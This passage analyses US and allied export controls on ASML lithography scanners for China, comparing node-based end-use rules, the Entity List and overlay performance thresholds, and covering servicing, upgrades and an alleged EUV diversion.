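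A chip's process node depends on the factory's whole sequence of exposure, deposition and etching, not on the scanner alone. Suppose two factories each use a 1980Di to print lines at a pitch of 80 nm. One etches the lines as printed and uses them in a 28 nm logic chip. The other uses multi-patterning to turn them into lines at a pitch of 40 nm, fine enough for a 7 nm chip.

When BIS moved scanners with overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm into their own entry, it described them as "node-agnostic". It noted in the same rule that multi-patterning lets older scanners make advanced-node chips.

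The same difficulty affects controls on companies that build chipmaking equipment. The October 2022 rules restricted the supply of parts to toolmakers in China, and several commenters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt toolmakers that served mature production. BIS narrowed the control in other ways but refused to limit it by technology level, because node-agnostic Chinese tools could also be used in advanced factories. It invited companies to identify any tools that only mature factories use.

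Defining the controlled scanners by process node would not solve the problem. According to Graphien, 14 nm logic needs only double patterning, so a control on any scanner "capable of" 14 nm production would probably restrict much the same machines as a control on immersion scanners.

### What the seller has to go on

The data sheet does not show the node, so the exporter depends on information about the factory. For example, a used NXT:1965Ci for sale in the United States falls under 3B991, which does not by itself require a licence for China. Under the end-use rule of October 2023, whether the sale needs a licence depends on what the exporter knows about the factory that will use the scanner.

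| What the exporter knows about the factory | Licence required by the end-use rule? |
|---|---|
| It produces advanced-node chips | Yes |
| It produces only less advanced chips | No |
| It produces chips, but the exporter does not know which kind | Yes |

A buyer's written statement that it makes only 28 nm chips is useful but not conclusive. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers such statements good practice and expects exporters to weigh them against other information they learn in the normal course of business.

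The order itself may contradict the statement. In December 2024, BIS published new red flags, warning signs that an exporter must resolve before going ahead. One is that a factory orders equipment designed for advanced-node production that it would not need at its declared level.

This warning is least useful for the scanners that are hardest to separate. An order for a 1980Di looks normal because mature factories have ordinary reasons to buy that series. An order for an NXT:2050i from a supposed 28 nm factory looks suspicious, but that machine is already in the strictest tier. The order might still alert companies that sell other equipment to the same factory.

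A factory can also change its process after the scanner arrives. Another red flag is a request to service or upgrade a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use. But a factory may not need to alter the scanner to start multi-patterning, so the supplier's engineers might see nothing unusual.

### Factories that run several nodes

A chipmaker may run production lines for several nodes on one site. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the test to each building. If a building produces any advanced-node chips, the control covers equipment for making any chips there. A scanner for a 28 nm line therefore needs a licence if another line in the same building makes 14 nm chips, but this rule would not require one if the 28 nm line were in a separate building.

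The buildings have to be physically separate. Another red flag that BIS added in December 2024 covers a building with a bridge, tunnel or other connection to one that makes advanced-node chips. BIS treats the two as a single facility unless it has issued an advisory opinion confirming that the first building's production node is not advanced, probably because a factory could move wafers between them for individual steps.

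The 2023 rule also depends on the kind of work done in a building. BIS worded it to include research factories that carry out early production steps, even if they never manufacture in volume. BIS left out buildings where engineers only develop chips, mainly to avoid restricting the design of consumer products, such as smartphone chips, that factories outside China would make. It also excluded packaging and testing that do not alter a chip's technology level.

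Applying the test to buildings makes it easier to follow, because an exporter can find out where a machine will stand more readily than which wafers it will process. But it also restricts mature lines that share a building with advanced ones. A chipmaker can avoid this by putting its advanced production in a separate building. The control then depends on scanners staying where the supplier delivered them. Moving one into the advanced building would change its end use and could require a licence.

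### What a node test does better

A node test is closer to what governments want to prevent. Performance thresholds need a separate list entry for each kind of tool, while a node-based end-use control can cover every kind of tool going to an advanced factory. It could also cover a new printing method before anyone has worked out which of its properties to measure.

It also interferes less with mature production. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security described its controls since 2022 as calibrated to affect advanced-node production without significantly affecting global commercial supply chains. The bureau acknowledged that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

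The benefit of a node-based control depends on how much the seller can learn about its customer. A seller that knows its customer makes only 28 nm chips can ship a tool that works at any node without a licence, but a seller that cannot find out is no better off than under a blanket requirement. BIS told commenters that the control will affect Chinese companies less if they are open with suppliers about their capabilities. This gives mature factories a reason to disclose what they make and advanced factories a reason to lie about it.

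The node limits for logic and flash have also lasted longer than the scanner limits. They are the same in the August 2026 text as in October 2023, while BIS has since moved one scanner tier to a new entry and added controls on upgrades.

The DRAM criterion shows that a node test can still need frequent revision. BIS rewrote it twice in about six weeks, once because chip designs were changing and once because its figures did not match real chips. One commenter on the flash criterion saw no security basis for restricting sales to flash factories, because flash memory was so widely available. BIS replied that it had chosen 128 layers to separate widely available memory from the kinds that concerned it. That fixed limit may become a problem, because it will cover more and more ordinary memory as manufacturers keep adding layers.

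## How does a control written by end use or end user compare?

BIS applies the advanced-node definition mainly through controls on what a buyer will do with its equipment. Section 744.23 of the EAR restricts goods by their end use. Section 744.6 restricts what Americans and American companies may do, even with foreign goods outside the EAR. BIS can also restrict a buyer by name through the Entity List. All three require the seller to investigate its customer, while a performance threshold requires it to know only how its machine performs.

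### What the seller has to know

Section 744.23 applies if, at the time of shipment, the seller has "knowledge" that the goods are going to a restricted use. Knowledge includes having reason to know, so a seller cannot safely ignore obvious signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls deliberate ignorance "self-blinding" and considers it a violation.

How much the seller knows also determines which goods need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers two situations. If the seller knows that a Chinese factory makes advanced-node chips, it needs a licence for anything subject to the EAR that will be used to develop or make chips there, even ordinary screws and tubing. If it knows only that the factory makes chips, it needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials,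 software and technology that have their own entries on the control list. Scanners have such entries, including the old models in 3B991. A seller that cannot find out the node may therefore ship tubing without a licence but needs one to ship a scanner.

A supplier can fall under the rule even when it is several steps away from the factory. One commenter asked BIS about an item used to make a second item, which would help make a third item for an advanced factory. BIS answered that the exporter of the first item needs a licence if it knows that the third item is for such a factory.

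BIS can also tell a seller that it needs a licence for a particular buyer because the risk of diversion is too high. Officials can give this notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. A seller that has received no notice still has to make its own enquiries.

### One scanner for a mixed-node factory

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker orders a used NXT:1965Ci scanner from an American dealer's warehouse in the United States. The chipmaker wants it for a 28 nm logic line, and it also makes 14 nm logic elsewhere on the same site. The scanner is a 3B991 item, so only its buyer or end use could make a licence necessary.

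The dealer checks the Entity List first. If the chipmaker is on it, its entry specifies which items need a licence and how officials will review applications. If not, the dealer must find out which building the scanner will go to. The dealer needs a licence if the two lines share a building or if it cannot tell whether they do. If the 28 nm line is in a separate, unconnected building, the dealer can ship without a licence.

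The dealer can compare the buyer's written statement with public information, market data and the machine's capability. It can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on the factory. The dealer's conclusion depends on evidence that another dealer might not have or might weigh differently, so commenters feared that two sellers could reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer.

If the dealer does need a licence, officials presume they will deny it when the buyer is headquartered in China, but approve it when the buyer is a factory in China owned by a company from the US or a close partner country. They review the application case by case when a foreign-made item not subject to these licence requirements does the same job, so the dealer could argue that a comparable scanner is on sale abroad. In October 2023, BIS offered a presumption of approval in such cases, so this argument carried more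 weight then.

If the chipmaker later moved the scanner to its 14 nm line, the chipmaker, not the dealer, would need a licence. The dealer would have done nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect the move when it shipped the machine. BIS would have to discover the move and then enforce American law against a Chinese company inside China.

### Limits on American people and companies

Section 744.23 does not apply to a scanner outside the EAR. But because the dealer is American, it would need a licence under section 744.6 to sell the 14 nm line such a scanner that it found in another country. BIS bases this rule on its power to stop "U.S. persons" from supporting weapons of mass destruction.

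According to the August 2026 text in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the rule covers authorising a shipment, delivering it and servicing the equipment. It applies to three kinds of transaction involving foreign items outside the EAR:

- any item for making chips at a factory that the American knows makes advanced-node chips
- listed types of chipmaking item for a factory whose node the American does not know
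- equipment in the strictest performance tier, which includes 3B001.f.1 scanners, for any user in China

The first two apply only to factories whose owner or ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The third is a performance threshold inside an end-use regulation. An American company cannot arrange the sale of an NXT:2050i to a Chinese 28 nm factory without a licence, even if the machine itself is outside the EAR.

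When companies asked how far responsibility extends within a firm, BIS replied that clerical staff who process orders or send invoices do not need a licence if they only carry out someone else's decision. Legal advice is also exempt. BIS would look at what executives knew or should have known, and restricting the information that reaches them to avoid the rules could itself be a violation.

In October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or close partner countries, unless a company from China or another embargoed country owns a majority of the employer. BIS wanted to avoid discouraging allied companies from employing Americans. An American engineer on ASML's staff can therefore service a scanner at an advanced Chinese factory without a licence under this section. The exemption covers only individuals, so an American servicing company would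 still need a licence to do the same work.

### Naming the buyers

The Entity List relieves sellers of some of this investigation. BIS used the list against Chinese chipmakers before it had a node-based rule. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, recounts that the US government listed Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and SMIC in 2020. Fujian Jinhua nearly went out of business. McGuire helped develop American export controls at the White House and the State Department and argues for stricter ones.

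In 2022, companies asked BIS to publish a list of restricted factories, saying it would save untold hours of enquiries. BIS agreed that naming buyers was preferable where possible, but warned that the list would never be complete and that sellers would still have to investigate companies not on it. Commenters on the 2023 rules made the same request.

BIS partly met it in December 2024 by giving the Footnote 5 label to nine newly listed organisations and seven existing entries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). They include factories and research centres connected to Huawei, subsidiaries of SMIC, and the memory company XMC, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. BIS exempted sales to these organisations from the factory provisions of section 744.23 because their Entity List entries already require a licence, so sellers no longer need to know the node for these buyers.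 At that time BIS was still reviewing comments on its 2023 rules.

A control on a named company still applies when the definition of an advanced chip changes. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the Chinese memory maker CXMT made DRAM with an 18 nm half-pitch, which the 2022 rule covered. They write that the formula BIS introduced in 2023 put the same process just above the limit, so CXMT was no longer restricted. An Entity List entry for CXMT would have continued to apply.

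But a chipmaker can set up a new company faster than BIS can list it. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei controlled many factories and suppliers that were not on the list, and estimated that its network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. This figure measures purchases rather than illegal diversion.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added red flags that address this problem. A seller must make further enquiries if a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a listed company, or orders something designed for a former customer that BIS has since listed. An order from a distributor with no factory is also suspicious if the supplier normally customises or installs the equipment. These warnings help most when the seller knew the original customer, since a dealer new to the market might not recognise the connection.

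### The linked SMIC buildings

"Facility" has been difficult to define since the October 2022 rule. BIS addressed the word's meaning in its first published answers to exporters' questions, according to the National Law Review. Some companies took "semiconductor fabrication facility" to mean only the clean room or the production floor. In 2023 BIS removed the words "semiconductor fabrication" and explained that "facility" meant a building.

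Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC factories that show the weakness of controls based on end use or end user. In October 2024, one was on the Entity List and made advanced logic chips, while the other could import a wider range of tools because it officially ran only mature processes. They argue that the two were effectively one factory, since a bridge with an automated overhead track connects them and wafers can move across it without leaving the clean environment.

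An advanced wafer could cross the bridge, go through a restricted step on a tool in the mature building, and return. The tool would never move, so an inspector would find it where the supplier had installed it. Patel and colleagues show that SMIC could do this, but they infer from the layout that it did and do not document any wafers crossing.

Five weeks later BIS published its red flag on connected buildings, without naming SMIC. This put the burden of proof on the exporter.

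John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, did not think this was enough. In a letter to the commerce secretary, he objected that BIS still applied different licensing policies to connected SMIC factories and asked for "stronger, not weaker, counter-diversion restrictions for facilities near each other", according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China*. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the more lenient policy for the Shanghai site covered only equipment for 200 mm wafers, while the most critical tools work only with 300 mm wafers. The remaining gap was therefore smaller for advanced equipment than the letter suggested.

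Moolenaar's wording would cover neighbouring factories as well as connected ones. Patel and colleagues report that an unlisted company, Pengjin, was building a clean room across the street from a listed maker of advanced logic chips. The red flag for linked buildings would not apply if the two were not physically connected. BIS could extend the restriction to a whole site or to buildings within a certain distance, but that would cover more factories that really make only mature chips.

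### Checking what happens after delivery

Patel and colleagues conclude that governments should assume they cannot control how a tool is used once it is in China. In their example, a supplier delivers a machine to a warehouse, and the buyer can then move it to any factory. BIS requires a licence if the machine goes to a user other than the one that ordered it, so the difficulty is detecting the move.

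BIS tried a more closely monitored arrangement in December 2024, when it created a licence exception called Restricted Fabrication Facility. It lets suppliers send older equipment to certain listed factories that do not currently make advanced-node chips. At first only one organisation qualified. Its conditions continue after delivery:

1. The exporter notifies BIS 45 days before shipping, with the buyer's address, the items and their price.
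2. It reports the installation of equipment within 30 days.
3. Every year, it confirms that the factory is not using the equipment for advanced-node chips.
4. If it learns that the factory has switched to advanced-node production, it informs BIS within one business day.

The exception excludes scanners in both controlled overlay tiers, but it does not exclude 3B991 models such as the 1965Ci. BIS expected to receive 306 advance notifications and 102 annual confirmations each year.

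Regular reports from exporters give BIS information that a single check at the border cannot provide. But an exporter can reliably confirm how a tool is used only if its staff can see the tool or its data. BIS has cited the presence of suppliers' engineers in Chinese factories as a safeguard against diversion, and it loses that source of information if it stops them from working there.

### Servicing machines already sold

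A threshold on sales applies when a scanner leaves the country. If ASML shipped an immersion scanner to China in 2018, the overlay limits that governments introduced in 2023 came too late to stop the sale. But the factory using that scanner still needs parts, software and engineers, and a government can restrict each of these according to what the factory makes now.

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026), ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip factories to do preventive maintenance, calibrate the tools and replace parts. The laser in a DUV scanner, for example, wears out.

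Performance thresholds can restrict some of this work because the control list covers parts "specially designed" for a listed scanner. They do not cover work on a machine below the threshold, or an engineer who recalibrates a scanner without bringing any controlled part or information, but an end-use rule can cover both.

The table shows who can service a foreign-made scanner that is outside the EAR. It covers the servicing work but not parts, which may need a separate licence.

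| Who does the work | Chinese-owned advanced factory | Chinese-owned mature factory |
|---|---|---|
| American company | Needs an American licence, with a presumption of denial | No American licence |
| Dutch or Japanese company | Home government generally allows it | Home government generally allows it |
| American engineer employed by a Dutch or Japanese company | No American licence under section 744.6 | No American licence under section 744.6 |

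An American company that does not know whether the factory is advanced also needs a licence. McGuire testified that the American rule led all American companies to stop on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese factories. Dutch and Japanese companies continued to work there, including at SMIC and Huawei sites. ChinaTalk found in 2026 that the Dutch and Japanese governments still allowed servicing, even of machines that their companies could no longer sell to China.

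Parts are more restricted than servicing visits. McGuire notes that allied governments control components specially designed for tools that they restrict throughout China. A Dutch engineer may therefore be free to visit a factory that has an NXT:2050i, while a replacement part for the machine needs a Dutch licence. American suppliers need a licence to send any part to a factory they know is advanced, whatever machine the part fits.

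BIS treats spare parts differently from parts for building new tools. Section 744.23 also restricts the supply of listed items to companies that develop or make chipmaking equipment in China. This provision does not apply to replacement parts for a finished scanner in a working chip factory. The supplier must instead consider which chips the factory makes, so a factory making mature chips can keep its machines running.

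McGuire believes China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's help. ChinaTalk is less certain, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, and Chinese factories could hire these engineers if the companies withdrew. Chinese suppliers might also provide some replacement parts. The US Congress is considering a ban on servicing by companies from allied countries in the MATCH Act.

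### Precision, proof and the gaps between allies

End-use rules can protect civilian trade better than a threshold can. The dealer's 1965Ci can go to a separate 28 nm factory without a licence, and American engineers can maintain it there. At an advanced factory, the same rules cover old scanners and ordinary supplies that no government would want to restrict throughout China.

This precision puts much of the burden on the seller. One commenter warned that a company unable to classify a factory would either abandon a lawful sale or apply for an unnecessary licence and perhaps lose the customer during the delay. BIS shared this concern but expected published guidance to reduce the problem, as it had with an earlier rule on military users. It also pointed out that companies can apply before they have an order and that a licence is generally valid for four years. But it acknowledged that some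 companies may already have stopped activities that the 2022 rule did not restrict.

A false statement by the buyer also does more damage under an end-use rule than under a performance threshold. A factory cannot change a new scanner's specifications by lying about its plans, but a convincing lie can remove the licence requirement under an end-use rule. The unknown-node provision limits this risk by requiring a licence when the seller is unsure, but it does not help when the seller is confident and wrong.

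Differences between countries weaken end-use controls further. Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that Japan and the Netherlands had largely matched American countrywide controls but not the Entity List or end-use rules. A year later, McGuire testified that allies restricted some additional advanced tools for advanced Chinese factories but still allowed sales of less advanced tools. SMIC South, which he described as China's most advanced factory, continued to receive allied tools and maintenance after losing access to American technology.

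American companies could avoid some restrictions too. Patel and colleagues give the example of an advanced etching chamber that the American toolmaker Lam could not send to China from its American factories. Lam could supply the same chamber to an advanced Chinese factory from Malaysia, as long as no US persons helped make, sell, install or service it. In December 2024, BIS responded to purchases of foreign-made tools by extending its jurisdiction, but it generally exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan.

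Allied governments may find American end-use rules harder to copy than a numerical threshold on a control list. To match the rules fully, the Netherlands and Japan would need to decide which Chinese factories are advanced, restrict ordinary goods sent to them and regulate the work of their own companies' engineers. They would also need to share information about buyers, or a factory that one government considers advanced could still get equipment and servicing from companies in another country.

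## Can a performance threshold be checked, and can it be avoided?

Under a performance threshold, the seller does not have to investigate its customer, but someone still has to establish how the machine performs. Wavelength and numerical aperture depend on the laser and the lens, so they are hard to dispute, but overlay is a test result, and the manufacturer designs the test, runs it and publishes the result.

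### What the overlay limit leaves open

The American definition of dedicated chuck overlay doesn't specify a test pattern, number of wafers or statistic, so the two stricter entries for scanners have no specified statistic for overlay. BIS did specify a statistic for mask-making tools and electron-beam writers. Even 3B991, the residual entry and the loosest for scanners, gives their alignment precision as a "3 sigma" figure, meaning three standard deviations.

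The explanation BIS published with the December 2024 changes does not add a test procedure. The EU entry has the same 1.50 nm limit, so European licensing offices also need to know which test result to compare with it.

To see how much the missing details could matter, suppose a scanner's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4 nm, so that three standard deviations are 1.2 nm. If "maximum" means the largest error found, the result depends on how many marks the manufacturer measures, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme value. The table uses ASML's usual test of 49 marks per exposure field on twelve wafers, and assumes 96 fields per wafer and independent errors.

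| Reported figure | Marks measured | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in one field | 49 | 1.0 nm |
| Three standard deviations | any large number | 1.2 nm |
| Largest error on one wafer | 4,704 | 1.5 nm |
| Largest error on twelve wafers | 56,448 | 1.7 nm |

The same machine could fall on either side of the 1.50 nm limit. Actual overlay errors form patterns across the wafer, so the differences would not match these exactly.

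BIS wrote the resolution condition in terms of a scanner's "capability to produce a pattern", but the overlay condition mentions only a maximum "value". This suggests that overlay is judged by a declared figure rather than the best result the machine could achieve, although the entry does not say so.

### The 1980Di on both sides of 1.50 nm

When ASML launched the NXT:1980Di in 2015, it announced a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.2 nm and a matched-machine overlay of about 2 nm. ASML's product page gives upper limits of 1.6 and 2.5 nm, both for the full wafer. A manufacturer has good reason to leave such a margin, because every machine it delivers has to meet the specification, while at launch it can announce a good early result. The best results for the NXT:2050i beat its specification by a similar margin.

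The 1980Di's demonstrated figure was 25% below its specification. The next table shows what would happen if governments used demonstrated results and other scanners had the same margin. The figures for the NXT:1950i and NXT:2000i come from Raaijmakers.

| Scanner | Published overlay | 25% lower | US entry by published figure | US entry by lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1950i | 3.0 nm | 2.25 nm | 3B991 | 3B993.f.1 |
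| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm | 1.88 nm | 3B991 | 3B993.f.1 |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | 1.20 nm | 3B993.f.1 | 3B001.f.1 |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | 1.05 nm | 3B001.f.1 | 3B001.f.1 |

Three of the four machines would move to a stricter entry, including a model from 2010.

Governments have evidently used the specification. If the 1.2 nm result had counted, the 2023 Dutch limit of 1.50 nm would already have covered the 1980Di, and BIS would not have needed a second tier to cover it. That limit is also exactly halfway between the published figures for the 1980Di and the 2000i.

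Using the specification gives a stable classification for each model, but it makes the classification depend on the manufacturer's guarantee. A manufacturer can put a machine under a looser control by giving a more cautious guarantee. It has a commercial reason not to do this, because chipmakers pay for better overlay and want it in the contract.

Outsiders cannot always find the single-machine overlay figure needed to check a tool against the limit. ASML's page for the newer NXT:1980Fi gives only a matched-machine overlay, 2.5 nm. On the four immersion scanners compared earlier, matched-machine overlay was 1.4 to 1.8 times the single-machine figure. Those ratios would put the 1980Fi's single-machine overlay between 1.4 and 1.8 nm, a range that includes the limit. The figure may be 1.6 nm, the same as the 1980Di's, but this is a guess based on the 1980Fi's model number and matched-machine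 overlay.

### Who could test the figure

A customs officer cannot measure the overlay of a scanner in crates because the test requires an installed, calibrated machine at a stable temperature. In ASML's version of the test, the scanner's own alignment sensor reads the marks, so an inspector who wanted an independent result would need a separate measuring tool. BIS considers tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm advanced enough to control, but an error of that size could misclassify the 1980Di, whose specification is only 0.1 nm from the limit. Repeated measurements would reduce random error but not a constant bias in the measuring tool.

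In practice, officials have to check documents. They can compare the figure in a licence application with the published specification, the sales contract and the test results for the individual machine. This is manageable because only two companies make immersion scanners. A false figure from ASML would contradict what the company promises chipmakers in other countries.

BIS could remove much of the doubt by specifying the statistic, the number of wafers and the marks to measure, and by stating whether the limit applies to a guaranteed figure or a test result. It would then have to update the procedure when testing methods changed, as it did for machine tools. A written procedure would matter most for a new scanner close to the limit, for which there is no established practice.

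### Designing a product to fit under a limit

Nvidia's AI chips are the best-known example of products designed around an American performance threshold. The October 2022 rule covered chips that met both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for connections to other chips. Nvidia reduced the connection speed of its A100 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its processing performance, and sold it in China as the A800. BIS dropped the connection-speed condition a year later. Nvidia then offered the H20, which had much less processing power than its best chips but fast memory.

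How much a buyer loses by accepting a permitted product depends on where the government sets the limit. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate that a recent change in American policy shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

With scanners, governments appear to have fitted the limits to existing products instead. ASML launched the 1980Di eight years before the Netherlands introduced the 1.50 nm limit, so it could not have chosen the machine's overlay to avoid that limit. There is no public evidence that ASML or Nikon has since designed a scanner to fall just outside a limit.

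Lithography scanners also change more slowly than AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the performance of Nvidia's datacentre chips in 16-bit calculations, a common format for AI, has doubled every 1.43 years. The published overlay of ASML's immersion scanners fell from 3 nm in 2010 to 1.4 nm in about 2019, halving in roughly eight years. A scanner maker therefore has fewer chances to redesign a product around a new limit, and regulators have more time to respond.

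A manufacturer could still specify a scanner below what its hardware can achieve, for example by choosing faster settings that worsen overlay. Raaijmakers reports that when a conference audience asked ASML's Bart Paarhuis about this in 2021, he said customers were not interested in trading overlay for speed. If a manufacturer did sell such a machine, officials would have to decide whether the limit applied to its settings at delivery or to the best overlay its hardware could reach, because BIS's wording does not specify which.

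The second overlay tier makes this kind of redesign less worthwhile. A scanner whose overlay was changed from 1.4 to 1.6 nm would leave the strictest American tier but enter the middle one, and it would still need a Dutch licence if it came from the Netherlands. To leave both tiers, the scanner would need an overlay worse than 2.40 nm, which would make it much less useful for multi-patterning.

A manufacturer can also improve properties that the threshold does not cover. The 1980Fi exposes 20% more wafers an hour than the 1980Di, which makes multi-patterning cheaper, but the extra speed does not affect its classification.

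### Improvements after the sale

A scanner's overlay can be improved after delivery. In 2015 ASML announced that it could upgrade every NXT:1970Ci to the performance of a 1980Di at the customer's factory, and that it had an upgrade path for earlier NXT models. It also offered an additional alignment sensor for the 1980Di to improve overlay further.

The December 2024 US rule deals with upgrades mainly by controlling items that increase a listed scanner's throughput by more than 1%. BIS also added software and technology controls, explaining that it wanted to restrict anything that could "modify or improve" DUV lithography equipment. But the text is narrower, referring to software for developing or producing middle-tier scanners and software that improves their productivity, but not to software that only improves their overlay. A month later, BIS added entries for overlay upgrades, which apply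 only if the upgrade also improves resolution.

Software can substantially improve overlay. ASML found that the pellicle, a thin film that protects the mask from dust, bends as the mask moves, which shifts the image by 0.5 to 1 nm. According to Raaijmakers, ASML corrected this with a model that predicts the bending and calculates the adjustment to within 0.1 to 0.2 nm. The correction mainly helps when a DUV scanner prints on top of a layer from an EUV machine. In a single-machine test, much of the error probably cancels out because it affects both layers in the same way. An upgrade like this could therefore help a factory make advanced chips without changing the overlay figure that governments use.

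The strictest tier has broader software controls. BIS requires a licence to send software to China if it is specially designed for the "use" of equipment in that tier, such as an NXT:2050i. The 1980Di is now in a separate entry, so this provision does not cover its operating software.

The December 2024 rule also covers software keys, the codes that let a customer run a program or a machine. BIS puts a key in the same control category as the software it unlocks, or in the corresponding software category if it unlocks hardware. If a new licence requirement takes effect after the sale, the supplier needs a licence for the next key, even if the buyer already had access. This gives the government some control over machines exported before the rule, if they depend on keys that expire.

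This change excludes keys that a supplier sells after delivery to switch on a feature already in the product. BIS acknowledged that such a feature can turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one, but it kept its existing policies, which vary by type of product, and asked for comments. If a manufacturer delivered a scanner with an overlay improvement switched off, the new provision on keys would not determine how to treat it.

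Separate tools that measure wafer shape and printed overlay can also give factories better results without changing the scanner's dedicated chuck overlay. BIS put these tools in the middle tier, so a Chinese factory that makes only mature chips may be able to buy them without an American licence.

### Used machines and parts

The overlay of a used scanner is harder to establish. Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, an undated advertisement on a marketplace for second-hand chipmaking equipment, lists a used machine and repeats ASML's general description of the model. It gives the operational status as "Unknown" and the configuration as "No Configuration", and has no documents attached. A buyer would need more information to know whether anyone had upgraded this scanner.

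Wear could also make overlay worse, because overlay depends partly on the flatness of the wafer table. Raaijmakers lists a more wear-resistant table among the improvements in the 2050i. If officials classified a used scanner by its current performance, a machine with a specification of 2.3 nm might wear past 2.40 nm, leave the middle tier, and return to it after a repair. Classifying by the original specification would avoid this problem but ignore later upgrades, so a sensible rule would use the original figure unless the machine has since been improved.

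The December 2024 rule addresses second-hand trade partly through a new red flag. A company must enquire further if it receives an order or request involving a controlled item and does not know whether earlier exports had the necessary licences. BIS applies this to requests for installation, servicing and upgrades as well as sales. Someone who moved a scanner without a licence might therefore have trouble getting legitimate support for it. The red flag is less useful if the buyer can get engineers and parts from outside the companies that follow these rules.

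The controls also have a gap for parts. The headings of 3B001 and 3B991 include specially designed components and accessories, but the heading that BIS wrote for 3B993 in December 2024 mentions only equipment. A component for an NXT:2050i can therefore fall under 3B001 with the machine, but a component from a 1980Di does not automatically share the complete scanner's tier and may fall into a looser category.

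### The suspicion about an EUV machine

EUV has the clearest limit, because its 13.5 nm light is far below the 193 nm threshold and no overlay test is needed. Even so, in June 2026 the American government suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick raised the matter with senior ASML executives in several meetings, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

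ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. It argued that moving a machine unnoticed would be close to impossible, and that operating one without ASML's knowledge would be even less plausible. An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus and weighs around 180 tonnes. ASML builds few of them and has to service them constantly.

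The US government published no evidence. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith and cited exports of EUV-related equipment, but they declined to provide evidence because the information was sensitive. Gore-Langton reports that ASML denied these exports too, and that the US government had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence.

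Five days later, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) described scepticism and even ridicule among industry observers. These machines are shipped in large cargo planes, and customers need extensive help installing and calibrating them. No public evidence for the allegation appears to have emerged since.

The physical facts make ASML's account more plausible than the allegation, at least for a complete, working machine. ASML should know how many machines it has built and where it services them, so officials could compare its records with the machines at customers' factories. If officials accounted for every machine, they could rule out a diverted one without searching China, although they would depend heavily on records from the company they suspected.

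Such an inventory would not settle the question of parts. ASML's published denial covers items specially designed for EUV, while "EUV-related equipment" could also include items with other uses. Officials would need to say which items they meant before anyone could check the claim. Parts are also easier to move than a 180-tonne machine, and the manufacturer may not service them.

Immersion scanners are harder to track than EUV machines because they are more numerous, have been on sale for longer and trade on a second-hand market. ASML's service records could help locate many of them, but a missing record would prove less than it would for an EUV machine, because the owner of an older scanner might have sold it, stored it, stripped it for parts or hired another company to maintain it.

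## Have the thresholds limited chip production in China?

Without EUV machines, Chinese chipmakers print their most advanced chips with immersion scanners. SMIC now makes a phone processor about as dense as chips from a TSMC process that uses EUV. China's output of such chips is still small, and the EUV ban is part of the reason. The overlay limits came after years of immersion scanner sales, so their effect is much harder to detect.

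### What ASML sold to China

The table gives China's share of ASML's sales. System sales cover only machines, while total sales also include servicing and upgrades. News reports often mix up the two figures.

| Period | System sales | Total sales | Immersion scanners (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | 26% |
| 2023 | 29% | 26% | 45% |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% | 70% |
| 2025 | 33% | – | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | – | – |
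| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | – | – |

The unit shares come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which Moolenaar chaired. The committee obtained data from ASML and four other toolmakers. The shares of sales are ASML's figures, reported in Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog-fueled surge* (2026), ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*, and articles by TechPowerUp and TrendForce.

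China's share of ASML's system sales fell faster than the value of those sales to China. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives total system sales of €21.8 billion in 2024 and €24.5 billion in 2025, so system sales to China fell from about €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion. Roughly half of the drop in share came from growth elsewhere, mostly in EUV. In October 2026 ASML still expected China to provide about 20% of its total sales for the year (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). If total sales matched the annual report's 2026 forecast of €34 to 39 billion, sales to China would be €7 to 8 billion, compared with €10.2 billion in 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*.

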